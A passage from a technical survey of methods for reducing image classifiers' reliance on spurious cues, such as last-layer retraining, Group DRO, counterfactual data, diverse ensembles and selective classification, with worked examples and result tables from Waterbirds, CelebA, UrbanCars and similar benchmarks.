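| Landbird on water | −2.20 + 2.94 = 0.74 | −2.20 |
| Landbird on land | −2.20 − 2.94 = −5.14 | −2.20 |

A positive score means "waterbird", so the original layer gets both mismatched photographs wrong. It always classifies by the background, like the background-only classifier described earlier. The new layer uses the same features but is right in 90% of photographs, whether or not the background matches.

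The results on real data show a similar exchange. The averages below weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

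DFR is less effective when the features favour one cue. When the team fitted a new final layer to a ResNet-50 using the repainted ImageNet pictures from the texture experiments, the network's shape bias rose only to 34.0%, compared with 81% after training the whole network on the same pictures. The final layer therefore explains only part of the neglect of shape.

### Features that mix two cues

A new final layer can only reweight the features it receives. If one feature is the sum of a bird cue and a water cue, raising its weight increases the influence of both. If another feature contains only the water cue, the layer can subtract it to cancel the water. It can't do this if no such feature exists, or if the two cues interact in a more complicated way.

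Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for mixed features in a skin-cancer classifier. Nearly half of the benign training images, and none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin. DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero, including those of neurons (single features) that responded mainly to patches. But it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one.

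This evidence comes from activation maps of selected images, and the team itself warns that such maps may be inaccurate. The accuracy figures don't settle the matter either:

| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Before the correction, accuracy on malignant lesions was almost the same with or without a patch. The network may simply have favoured "benign", the class of 88% of its training images, and the balanced set would correct that too. After the correction, accuracy in both classes was higher on images with a patch. The team had pasted the patches onto the malignant images, so the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

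*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a score for how much each neuron depends on a spurious cue. It finds that networks only partially separate spurious cues from other cues, and that the degree of separation varies with the architecture. A correction that works on one architecture may therefore not work on another.

One response is to look for cleaner features in earlier layers. Hameed and colleagues gather features from all layers, keep those with the largest weights in a trial classifier, and apply DFR to them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on a collection of skin lesions, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gain on skin lesions is about as large as the variation between runs. Most of the selected features still came from late layers.

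In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trace much of the mixing to the averaging that usually comes just before a convolutional network's final layer. The network has a grid of values for each feature, one value per location in the image, and it averages each grid into one number. Suppose a feature responds to both feathers and ripples, and its grid has only two locations, the bird and the water. A grid with 8 at the bird and 0 at the water averages to 4, and so does a grid with 0 at the bird and 8 at the water, so the final layer receives the same number in both cases.

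Their method, DAR, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module computes the weights from each image, and the developer trains the module together with a new final layer on balanced data. With a weight of 0.9 on the bird and 0.1 on the water, the two grids above give 7.2 and 0.8.

Chew and Wang measured the effect using stacked images of a digit and a photograph. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another image and calculated the photograph's share of the total change in the output. The share was 69.9% after ordinary training, 81.6% after DFR and 95.2% after DAR. A network trained without the spurious correlation reached 95.6%. Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the final layer adjusts more values than DAR does but reached 85.7%, so DAR's gain doesn't come just from adjusting more values.

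The gains in accuracy on mismatched images were smaller:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and photograph | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DFR scored 73.3% on Waterbirds here, compared with the 92.9% that Kirichenko's team reached with a larger, pretrained network. Much of that gap is probably because these networks started from random values. DAR also depends on the cues being in different places. On coloured digits, where colour and shape overlap completely, it did no better than DFR.

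### Changing the data or the training

If the features lack the core cue, the developer has to change what the whole network learns from. The most direct way is to balance the groups. Subsampling does this by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest. In the Waterbirds training set the smallest group has 56 images, so only 224 of the 4,795 remain, but a pretrained network trained on such a subset reached 89.1% accuracy on its worst group. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, keeps all the images and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. It reached 91.4%. Both methods need a label for the spurious cue on every training image. "Just Train Twice" needs no such labels for training. It trains one network, then gives extra weight in a second round to the examples that network got wrong, which are probably mismatched.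 It reached 86.7%, but its developers still used cue labels on the validation set to choose settings.

Another approach penalizes the network for using a part of the image that someone has marked as irrelevant. In a simple version, the loss becomes

usual loss + λ × Σ_p m_p (∂f/∂x_p)²

where m_p is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This suits a hospital tag in a corner. It can't separate cues that share a location, such as the size of an ovarian follicle and its layers of cells. The penalty also covers only small changes. The earlier gull classifier that uses only the larger of its two numbers would pay no penalty for the water as long as the bill was visible.

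When a spurious cue has no fixed location, the developer can instead penalize the classifier's sensitivity to a concept vector v that represents the cue. The penalty is the square of that sensitivity, (∇f · v)². Computing v requires images of one class with and without the cue.

Counterfactual training adds edited images in which one cue has changed and the others have not. A developer who knows the cue and can cut out the object can make these images by pasting each bird onto the other kind of background. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) doesn't require the developer to know the cue. An image generator alters a photograph just enough to change the network's prediction, and a human expert then judges whether the class has really changed. If the network classifies a smiling face as "not smiling" only because a watermark has faded, the image goes into the training set with the label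 "smiling". Unlike DFR and Group DRO, CFKD can work even if the original data contain no mismatched examples.

Input dropout blanks out random pixels during training, so the network can't depend on a few particular pixels. Carter and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet20's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about 1.5 percentage points and raised its accuracy on corrupted ones by about 6. It may help a network that uses too few cues, but it does little against a wrong cue such as a lake, which is still recognizable with some pixels missing.

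| Method | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| DFR and DAR | Cue labels for a small balanced set |
| Subsampling and Group DRO | Cue labels for all training images |
| Penalty on marked regions | A mask of the irrelevant region in each image |
| Penalty on a concept | Cue labels for some images of one class |
| CFKD | An image generator and an expert to judge the edited images |
| Input dropout | Nothing beyond the usual class labels |

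### When mismatched examples are scarce

Most published comparisons have hundreds of mismatched examples. Delzer and Bender compared five methods on the image sets from their tests of SpRAy, the clustering method described earlier, in which each mismatched group had only eight training images and two validation images. They also used a collection of 1,507 follicle images with a milder imbalance. P-ClArC removes a concept's direction from the features, and RR-ClArC is the concept penalty described above. The table gives the mean of the four groups' accuracies. Methods that needed cue labels had the true ones.

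| Task and spurious cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, watermark opacity | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer, colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
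| Cancer, cue uneven in one class only | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings tested. But it used a network trained on a balanced version of the data in place of a human expert, so it had information that the other methods lacked. Bender also appears to have helped develop CFKD.

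Delzer and Bender's setup put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, they reused training images for DFR's balanced set, usually 32 of them, and they adjusted the existing final layer instead of fitting a new one. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was almost zero and the layer barely changed. On the follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly, DFR gained ten points. Its poor results elsewhere are therefore weak evidence against the method as Kirichenko and colleagues designed it, though a developer with so few mismatched images may have no better way to apply it.

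Having only two validation images per group made the choice of settings unreliable for every method that used them. A classifier that is right on 60% of a group has a 36% chance of classifying both images correctly, and would then look perfect on that group. The validation set for the follicles was also small, and the settings chosen for P-ClArC gave 76.6% on the test set, while another version of its concept vector would have given 81.1%.

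Wrong cue labels made this worse. With labels from SpRAy, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles, below the uncorrected network. A developer with a few dozen mismatched examples may gain more from finding or making others than from choosing between methods.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Correcting a network for one spurious cue can make it more dependent on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset, UrbanCars, to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). Each image shows an urban or country type of car against a background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside the car. The background and the object each independently match the type of car in 95% of training images.

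The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost when one or both cues were mismatched, compared with their accuracy on data like the training data.

| Training | Accuracy on data like the training data | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
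| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR, background labels | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |

When the developer labelled only the background, the loss from a mismatched object more than doubled under Group DRO and rose slightly under DFR.

The two-feature example shows how this can happen even if the network learns nothing new about the object. We can add an object feature that matches the class in 95% of training images, so its weight is also 2.94. If the core feature, with a weight of 2.20, indicates the car, a positive score is now correct.

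| Mismatched cue | Score with all three cues | Score without the background |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.20 − 2.94 + 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 + 2.94 = 5.14 |
| Object only | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 |
| Both | 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.68 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 |

The background had outweighed the object whenever the object pointed to the wrong class, so with the background removed, the object outweighs the car. Real networks also seem to roughly add their cues together, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores on Waterbirds were close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background separately. Retraining the whole network may add to the effect, because the dominant cue no longer slows the learning of the other one.

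Worst-group accuracy can rise even when a correction makes the classifier rely more on another cue. In UrbanCars, accuracy was worst on images with both cues mismatched, and Group DRO with background labels raised it from 28.4% to 39.5%, although reliance on the object also increased. To detect this, an auditor has to measure how much accuracy drops when only one cue is mismatched, for each cue, before and after the correction. Images with both cues mismatched can be rare. If two independent cues each match the class in 95% of photographs, only 20 of 8,000 will have both mismatched, so the auditor may have to make some by cutting and pasting.

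Methods that need no cue labels have the same problem. Cutout, which blanks a square patch of each training image, left both losses in UrbanCars almost unchanged, at 15.8 points for a mismatched background and 10.4 for a mismatched object. CutMix, which replaces the patch with part of another training image, reduced the object loss to 4.8 points but tripled the background loss to 45.0.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had listed. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures to reduce its use of texture gained 52 points on cartons. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so this 12-point difference is six pictures and is weaker evidence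 than the results on UrbanCars.

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" proposes training a separate final layer for each known shortcut, on images altered to disrupt that shortcut, and combining the layers according to which alteration a new image most resembles. On UrbanCars, the method's accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the background was misleading, 2.7 when the accompanying object was, and 5.9 when both were. The method needs no cue labels, but the developer must know every shortcut in advance and have a way to alter each one. To find a shortcut that nobody has listed, the auditor has to search the corrected network again with the methods that found the original shortcut.

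## Combining networks that rely on different cues

A developer can combine several networks that use different cues instead of retraining one network to use more of them. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks into one decision, usually by averaging their scores. In the simplest kind, the networks have the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting values. Such an ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that it uses more of the evidence.

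### Two cues for each class

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) explain the gain with their multi-view theory in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. Their thought experiment has two classes with two cues each. Suppose the classes are cars, with wheels and headlights as cues, and cats, with eyes and whiskers. Both cues for the right class are visible in 80% of photographs, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Each photograph also contains a cue for the other class, a tenth as strong, because headlights can look a little like a cat's eyes.

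A single network then learns as follows:

1. It picks up one cue for each class, whichever its random starting values happen to favour.
2. These cues are enough for 90% of the training photographs: the 80% that show both cues and the 10% that show only the one it learned. The loss on these photographs falls close to zero, so they hardly change the weights any more.
3. The other 10% are too few to teach the network the second cue. It memorizes them instead, for example by their noise.

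The network reaches 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 90% on new ones. The second step resembles gradient starvation, except that here chance decides which cue the network learns first.

Another network with different starting values may learn the other cues. The table shows how two such networks score a car photographed from the front, with its headlights visible and its wheels hidden.

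| Network | Cues it learned | Score for "car" | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wheels and eyes | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | Headlights and whiskers | 1 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Network A is wrong by only a small margin because its cue for cars is missing from the photograph, so B's score outweighs A's in the average. If A instead relied on a cue that strongly indicated the wrong class, such as a lake behind a landbird, its score could cancel or outweigh B's. Averaging therefore helps more when a cue is missing than when it is misleading.

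### The theorem

The formal version has k classes with two cues each. A share μ of the images show only one of their class's cues clearly. F is a single trained network, and G = (F₁ + … + F_L)/L is the average of L networks, up to a scaling factor. For a two-layer convolutional network and a large k, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the following holds with high probability:

- F makes no errors on the training images, but 0.49μ ≤ P(F is wrong) ≤ 0.51μ on new ones.
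- P(G is wrong) ≤ 0.01μ, and the detailed theorem tightens this to 0.001μ.
- A new network that learns to copy G's outputs on the training images has the same low error limit as G.
- A network that learns to copy one other network has an error of at most 0.26μ.

A single network misses one of the two cues for almost every class, so it fails on about half of the images that show only one cue. If each network has an even chance of learning a given cue, all L networks miss it with probability 1/2^L. The error is then about 0.5μ for one network, 0.25μ for two and 0.001μ for ten, where μ is the share of images that show only one cue. The last result in the list corresponds to the two-network case, because the copying network adds the other network's cues to its own.

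Distillation means training a network to copy the outputs of another network or an ensemble. It can teach the network a cue that it did not learn from the correct labels alone. Suppose a photograph labeled "car" shows wheels and headlights, along with a trace of a cat's eyes that the label does not record. Together, networks A and B give "car" 2 points and "cat" 0.1. A new network that has learned only headlights and whiskers gives "cat" 0, so it has to learn to detect eyes to match the 0.1.

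### What the comparisons show

Allen-Zhu and Li tested these ideas on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using a network called ResNet-28-2.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, average of ten | 76.4% |
| Ten networks averaged | 81.1% |
| One network trained to copy the ten | 79.0% |
| One network trained to copy another | 78.1% |
| Ten networks trained jointly as one | 73.2% |

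The ten networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Averaging must therefore have helped because the networks made different errors, and not merely because it made up for a few badly trained ones.

The network that copied the ensemble gained more than half of the ensemble's advantage without being any larger. A network of this size can therefore represent much of what the ensemble learned, even though it did not learn this through ordinary training.

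Joint training adjusted the same ten networks together to reduce the loss of their combined output. It did worse than a single network, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come from its larger number of weights. The theory suggests that this is because once one network has learned to detect wheels, the shared loss is low, and training does little to make the others learn headlights. With wider networks, joint training did slightly better than a single network, but still worse than averaging. For ResNet-28-10, the figures were 81.5% for one network, 81.8% for four trained jointly and 84.7% for ten averaged.

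Allen-Zhu and Li found the reverse pattern in models that can only reweight fixed, random features. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, joint training reached 41.5%, averaging 38.3% and a single model 31.9%, while a model trained to copy the ensemble reached only 31.4%. These ensembles do better simply because they have more features, which a single model can't copy because its own are fixed. Ordinary networks learn their features, so a single network could copy much of the ensemble's advantage.

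Two further results fit the theory. Averaging ten networks that had each copied the ensemble raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 4.8 for the original ten, which is expected if the copies had already learned most of the same cues. Averaging did not generally help on artificial data drawn from bell curves, which had no separate cues.

The evidence that real photographs have this structure is less direct. Allen-Zhu and Li used an intermediate layer of a trained network as the input for new networks. When they kept only an eighth of the layer's channels, the accuracy of a single new network fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but an ensemble's accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. They conclude that the images contain several usable cues and that ensembles collect them. They also show attribution maps that highlight different parts of a car for different networks, but such maps can be misleading,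 as the watermark experiments showed.

### A challenge from repeated copying

*Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) questions whether copying works by adding cues. If it does, a network that copies a copy should learn even more cues. Each round of copying should gain about half as much as the one before, by the arithmetic above.

A ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10, and new networks of the same design were then trained to copy it over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.84% in the first round, then fell to 95.60% and 95.59% in the next two, where the theory would predict further gains of about 0.13 and 0.07 points. With heavier alterations to the training images and a different balance between the labels and the copied outputs, accuracy rose in every round, from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%. These differences are small, and each figure is the average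 of only three runs.

Pham and colleagues suggest that copying leads to "flatter minima", where small changes to the trained weights raise the loss less. Their results weaken the theory's account of copying but are less relevant to ordinary ensembles, whose members could still use different cues.

### Do larger sufficient sets mean fuller use of the evidence?

Carter and colleagues averaged five networks of each of their three designs, and also all 15. These ensembles had larger minimal sufficient sets of pixels than their members. The ResNet18 ensemble was also more accurate than a single ResNet18, scoring 96.1% versus 95.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 77.0% versus 75.1% on corrupted ones.

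To explain both results, they propose that an ensemble can reach high confidence only when several networks detect their own patterns at the same time, because sufficient sets rarely transfer between networks.

The larger sets could also follow from the averaging itself. Suppose five networks choose between two classes, and each gives the right class a lead of 6 points when its own sufficient set is visible and no lead otherwise. A confidence of 99% requires an average lead of about 4.6 points.

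| Members whose sets are visible | Average lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 6.0 | 99.8% |

With a threshold of 99%, the search has to keep four members' sets. If it only has to keep the right class ranked first, as in ReX, one set is enough. The ensemble still uses all five sets, since masking any of them lowers its score.

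Lower confidence can also enlarge the sets in a single network. In Carter and colleagues' rescaling test, described earlier, a ResNet18's average set grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image although its answers stayed the same. Part of the increase may come from a change in the mix of images measured, since fewer reached 99% confidence after the rescaling. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble also lowers confidence whenever its members disagree.

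To separate these effects, an auditor could adjust the ensemble and a single network to similar levels of confidence, then compare their sets on the same images. Masking one member's set at a time would show how much the ensemble still depends on it. Even if the ensemble's set were clearly larger, the extra pixels might not belong to the object, since five networks could rely on five different spurious patterns.

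### When every member learns the same cue

The multi-view theory assumes that random starting values can decide which cue a network learns. These values may make no difference if one cue is much simpler than the others. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest cue in their artificial datasets. Shuffling all the more complex cues had no effect on the ensembles.

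Adding networks to an ensemble may not help if each is very unlikely to learn a particular cue. If ten networks each independently have a 1% chance of learning it, all ten will miss it about 90% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if each has a 50% chance. Shah and colleagues suggest that ordinary ensembles gain accuracy by combining several simple but noisy cues, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape.

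Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, extended the stacked images of digits and photographs to four parts: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a small photograph. All four indicated the class in the training images. They trained 32 networks with different starting values and tested them on images in which only one part was still informative. The best network scored 99.7% when that part was the digit. For each of the other three parts, the best score was between 50.0% and 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

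### Penalizing similar gradients

To make the networks differ, Teney and colleagues train them together and add a penalty to the loss:

Σᵢ lossᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

Here hₖ is the input to the classifiers for training example k, gᵢ is classifier i's highest class score, ∇gᵢ is the gradient of that score with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the input has one value for the bird and one for the water. Two classifiers that both have the gradient (0, 3) respond only to the water, and their penalty is 0 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9. If the gradient of one classifier changes to (4, 0), that classifier responds only to the bird, and the penalty falls to 0.

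The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each collection when only one part of the image was informative. The networks in the last column were trained on images where only that part was informative, so their accuracy shows how well this design can learn each part.

| Informative part | 32 ordinary networks | 32 with the penalty | 96 with the penalty | Trained on this part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
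| Digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

Together, the networks trained with the penalty used all four parts, though each network usually did well on only one.

The gains on natural images were smaller. One dataset shows six activities in settings that differ between training and test, such as climbing on rock and climbing on ice. With 64 classifiers, the diversity penalty raised the ensemble's accuracy from 63.1% to 66.1% and the best member's from 64.9% to 67.1%. But penalizing large scores, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed as a remedy for gradient starvation, gave 65.2% and 67.0% without requiring the classifiers to differ. Most of the improvement may therefore not come from diversity.

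Another dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The team trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth. The penalty raised the best member's average accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2%. The ensemble reached 82.5%, slightly less than a typical member's 82.9%.

Teney and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best members, so these figures are the upper limit for any selection method. To check that these members had not done well by chance, they took the ones that did best on paintings and tested them on detecting horses and people in a different collection. The AUC was 0.80 with the penalty and 0.75 without it.

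### Disagreeing on unlabelled images

D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains networks one after another. The first learns in the usual way. The second has to fit the labelled training images while disagreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled images. For two classes, it minimizes

loss on labelled images + α Σ −log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

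The sum runs over the unlabelled images, α sets the strength of the second term, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to one class, such as "waterbird". If p₁ is 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when p₂ is also 0.9, 0.69 when p₂ is 0.5, and 0.20 when p₂ is 0.1.

If the first network relies on the background, it classifies unlabelled images of waterbirds on land as landbirds. The second network can disagree by relying on the bird, and it doesn't need labels for these images to do so. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case with two yes-or-no cues that always match the label in training. If the first network uses one cue and the unlabelled data contain the two cue combinations missing from training equally often, the best second network uses only the other cue.

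D-BAT was tested with unlabelled images from the same source as the test images and with unlabelled images from elsewhere. The table compares an ordinary network with whichever of two D-BAT networks was more accurate on validation images.

| Dataset | Unlabelled images like the test images | Other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
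| Digit and photograph | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% → 88.7% | – |
| Office-Home, everyday objects | 50.4% → 51.1% | 51.7% → 51.7% |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | 80.3% → 93.1% | 80.3% → 88.8% |

In the first three datasets, the spurious cue matched the label in every training image, so Group DRO would not help. D-BAT can work without labelled images where the cue and label don't match, but it still needs images in which the cues indicate different labels.

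D-BAT can fail if the unlabelled images are easy to tell from the training images. If they all came from a different camera, for example, the second network could learn to detect the camera. It could then use the background on the training images and reverse its answer on the others, which would satisfy both parts of the objective without learning anything about birds. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice of unlabelled images can introduce a new shortcut in this way.

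The disagreement can also make an ensemble less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, using images from the other five as D-BAT's unlabelled data, then tested them on CIFAR-100 images. The ordinary ensemble was often more than 90% confident in its answer, while the D-BAT ensemble was less than 70% confident in most of its answers. On the training classes, the D-BAT ensemble was slightly less accurate, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

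### Removing what the first network used

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, force the difference by changing the second network's input. Their method, OrthoP, has four steps:

1. Train a network f₁ by minimizing loss(f₁(x), y) as usual.
2. Find the few strongest directions in its first layer of weights. Let P be the matrix that keeps only the part of an input along those directions.
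3. Train a second network by minimizing loss(f₂(x − Px), y), so that it never receives that part.
4. Average the scores of the two networks.

Yunis's method, described earlier, blocks directions inside every layer, whereas OrthoP removes them only from the input. Morwani and colleagues prove that the second network uses different cues from the first if the cues are independent within each class and only one of them separates the classes with a single cut.

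The networks in these experiments had one hidden layer of 100 units and received 2,048 features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the first network depended almost entirely on three directions. Replacing everything else with the values from another image lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%. Replacing those three directions instead lowered it to 62.5%.

To see whether the two networks made different mistakes, they computed

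mistake diversity = 1 − (images both get wrong / errors of the more accurate network)

If the more accurate network makes 100 errors and the other makes 85 of the same ones, the diversity is 15%.

| Dataset | Two independently trained networks | OrthoP |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.9% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet subset, ten classes | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet subset, two classes | 3.9% | 21.2% |
| Digit and photograph | 0% | 5.6% |

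The independently trained networks made nearly all the same errors, probably because they shared the same fixed features. OrthoP made the errors more diverse, but on Waterbirds the less accurate network still made about 85% of the more accurate one's errors. On the digit and photograph images, the measured diversity varied so much between runs that the increase may not be real.

The OrthoP ensemble also kept more of its accuracy when the team added random noise to the features. This doesn't show that the ensemble is better at classifying a bird on the wrong background. If the three removed directions contain information about both the bird and the water, the second network loses some of each.

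### Does forced diversity beat random diversity?

A method that forces networks to differ is only worth using if it beats an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Yunis compared the two in 2026, with mixed results. For images, Yunis joined the features of several networks, fitted a linear classifier to them, and tested it on data unlike the training data. Ordinary ensembles did much better than a single network with more weights. Ensembles of networks with barred directions did no better than ordinary ones, even though barring directions had made networks use the photograph in the stacked images.

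A different penalty, based on a measure called CKA, did beat ordinary ensembles on images by a substantial margin. CKA compares two networks by which examples each represents as similar. If one network groups photographs by background and another by bird, their CKA is low.

In language models, no version of this penalty beat an ordinary ensemble. Yunis also tried rewarding networks for making different predictions, and tried giving extra weight to the pieces of text that earlier networks had predicted wrongly or with high certainty, but none of these made a significant difference. A method that works on stacked images therefore may not work on a practical task, and developers should include an ordinary ensemble in any comparison.

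### Choosing members

Any method that forces networks to differ can produce networks that differ in useless ways. For example, a network can satisfy a diversity penalty by using the noise in the training images to memorize them. The developer can find such networks by testing them on held-out images, where memorization doesn't help.

The developer can't use ordinary held-back images to tell which of the remaining members use core cues, because a background-only network also scores well on them. They need images in which the cues suggest different labels, or someone who can work out which cue each member uses. Teney and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the extra information is needed only for choosing among trained networks, not for training them.

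The number of images needed to choose a network depends on how different the candidates are. A few dozen mismatched photographs are enough to distinguish a bird network that classifies 90% of them correctly from a background network that classifies 10% correctly, but not to choose among 64 similar networks. With 100 test images and a true accuracy of 83%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.8 points. If all 64 networks were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would appear about 9 points better than average by luck alone. Real networks share many errors, which reduces this effect, but it could still exceed the penalty's gain on PACS, which was only 1.3 points.

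Teney and colleagues warn that if a collection has too few networks, a single network may mix core and spurious cues, and if it has too many, several may each learn only part of a useful rule. They found no general way to choose the number of networks, though larger collections usually did better in their experiments.

Averaging the scores of all the networks can bring the shortcut back. In the two-feature example from the previous section, the bird contributed 2.20 points and the background 2.94. If two separate networks give these scores for a landbird on water, their average is (−2.20 + 2.94)/2 = 0.37, so the combined prediction is wrongly "waterbird". The developer could keep only the bird network, or weight each network by its accuracy on mismatched images. The developer could also join the features of all the networks and fit a new final layer on a balanced set, as in DFR. The new layer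 can combine core cues from different networks and give the background little or no weight.

### The cost of several networks

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation to train and to run as one. Distillation avoids the extra computation at run time by training one network to copy the ensemble's outputs. But the copy can learn any shortcut that influences those outputs. It also gives a single answer, so the user can no longer see when the members disagree. Seeing such disagreement was the main benefit of a second cue in the earlier calculation with the bill and the feet.

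Teney and colleagues reduced computation by giving all the classifiers the same feature extractor, and ran every experiment on one laptop. Pagliardini and colleagues object that a shared, pretrained extractor limits the classifiers to the cues it has kept. If it has discarded the shape of the bill, no penalty on the classifiers can recover it. D-BAT trains complete networks, which takes more computation per network, but two networks were enough for most of its results.

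Auditing an ensemble also takes more computation. Backward selection on one CIFAR-10 photograph would take about 5 million network runs for an ensemble of ten. Testing each member's reliance on a few named cues takes far fewer runs, only one per member for each altered image, and also shows whether the members use different cues.

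## Checking how much evidence supports a single identification

The cues used by a retrained network or a varied ensemble will still be missing or misleading in some photographs. To check for this, a system in use can estimate how many of the available cues support each answer, then accept the answer, abstain or send the case to a person.

Researchers call a system that may decline to answer a selective classifier. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the usual rule: compute a score s for each input, where a higher s means an error is more likely, and accept the answer if s is no higher than a threshold τ. Two figures describe the result:

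- share accepted = inputs with s ≤ τ / all inputs
- error rate = wrong answers with s ≤ τ / inputs with s ≤ τ

This literature calls the share accepted "coverage", which has nothing to do with coverage as the share of available cues that support a decision.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) says that the score is often based on the network's own confidence. But a network that classifies birds by the lake behind them will be confident whenever the lake is clear. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) makes the related point that a well-behaved confidence threshold can still fail to respond when the evidence disappears.

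Two older methods assess the support for a single prediction, but neither counts how many cues support it. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2019), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, measure how well similar training examples support the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) simulates users who distrust a random quarter of the features, and counts a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changes it.

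### Comparing sufficient sets

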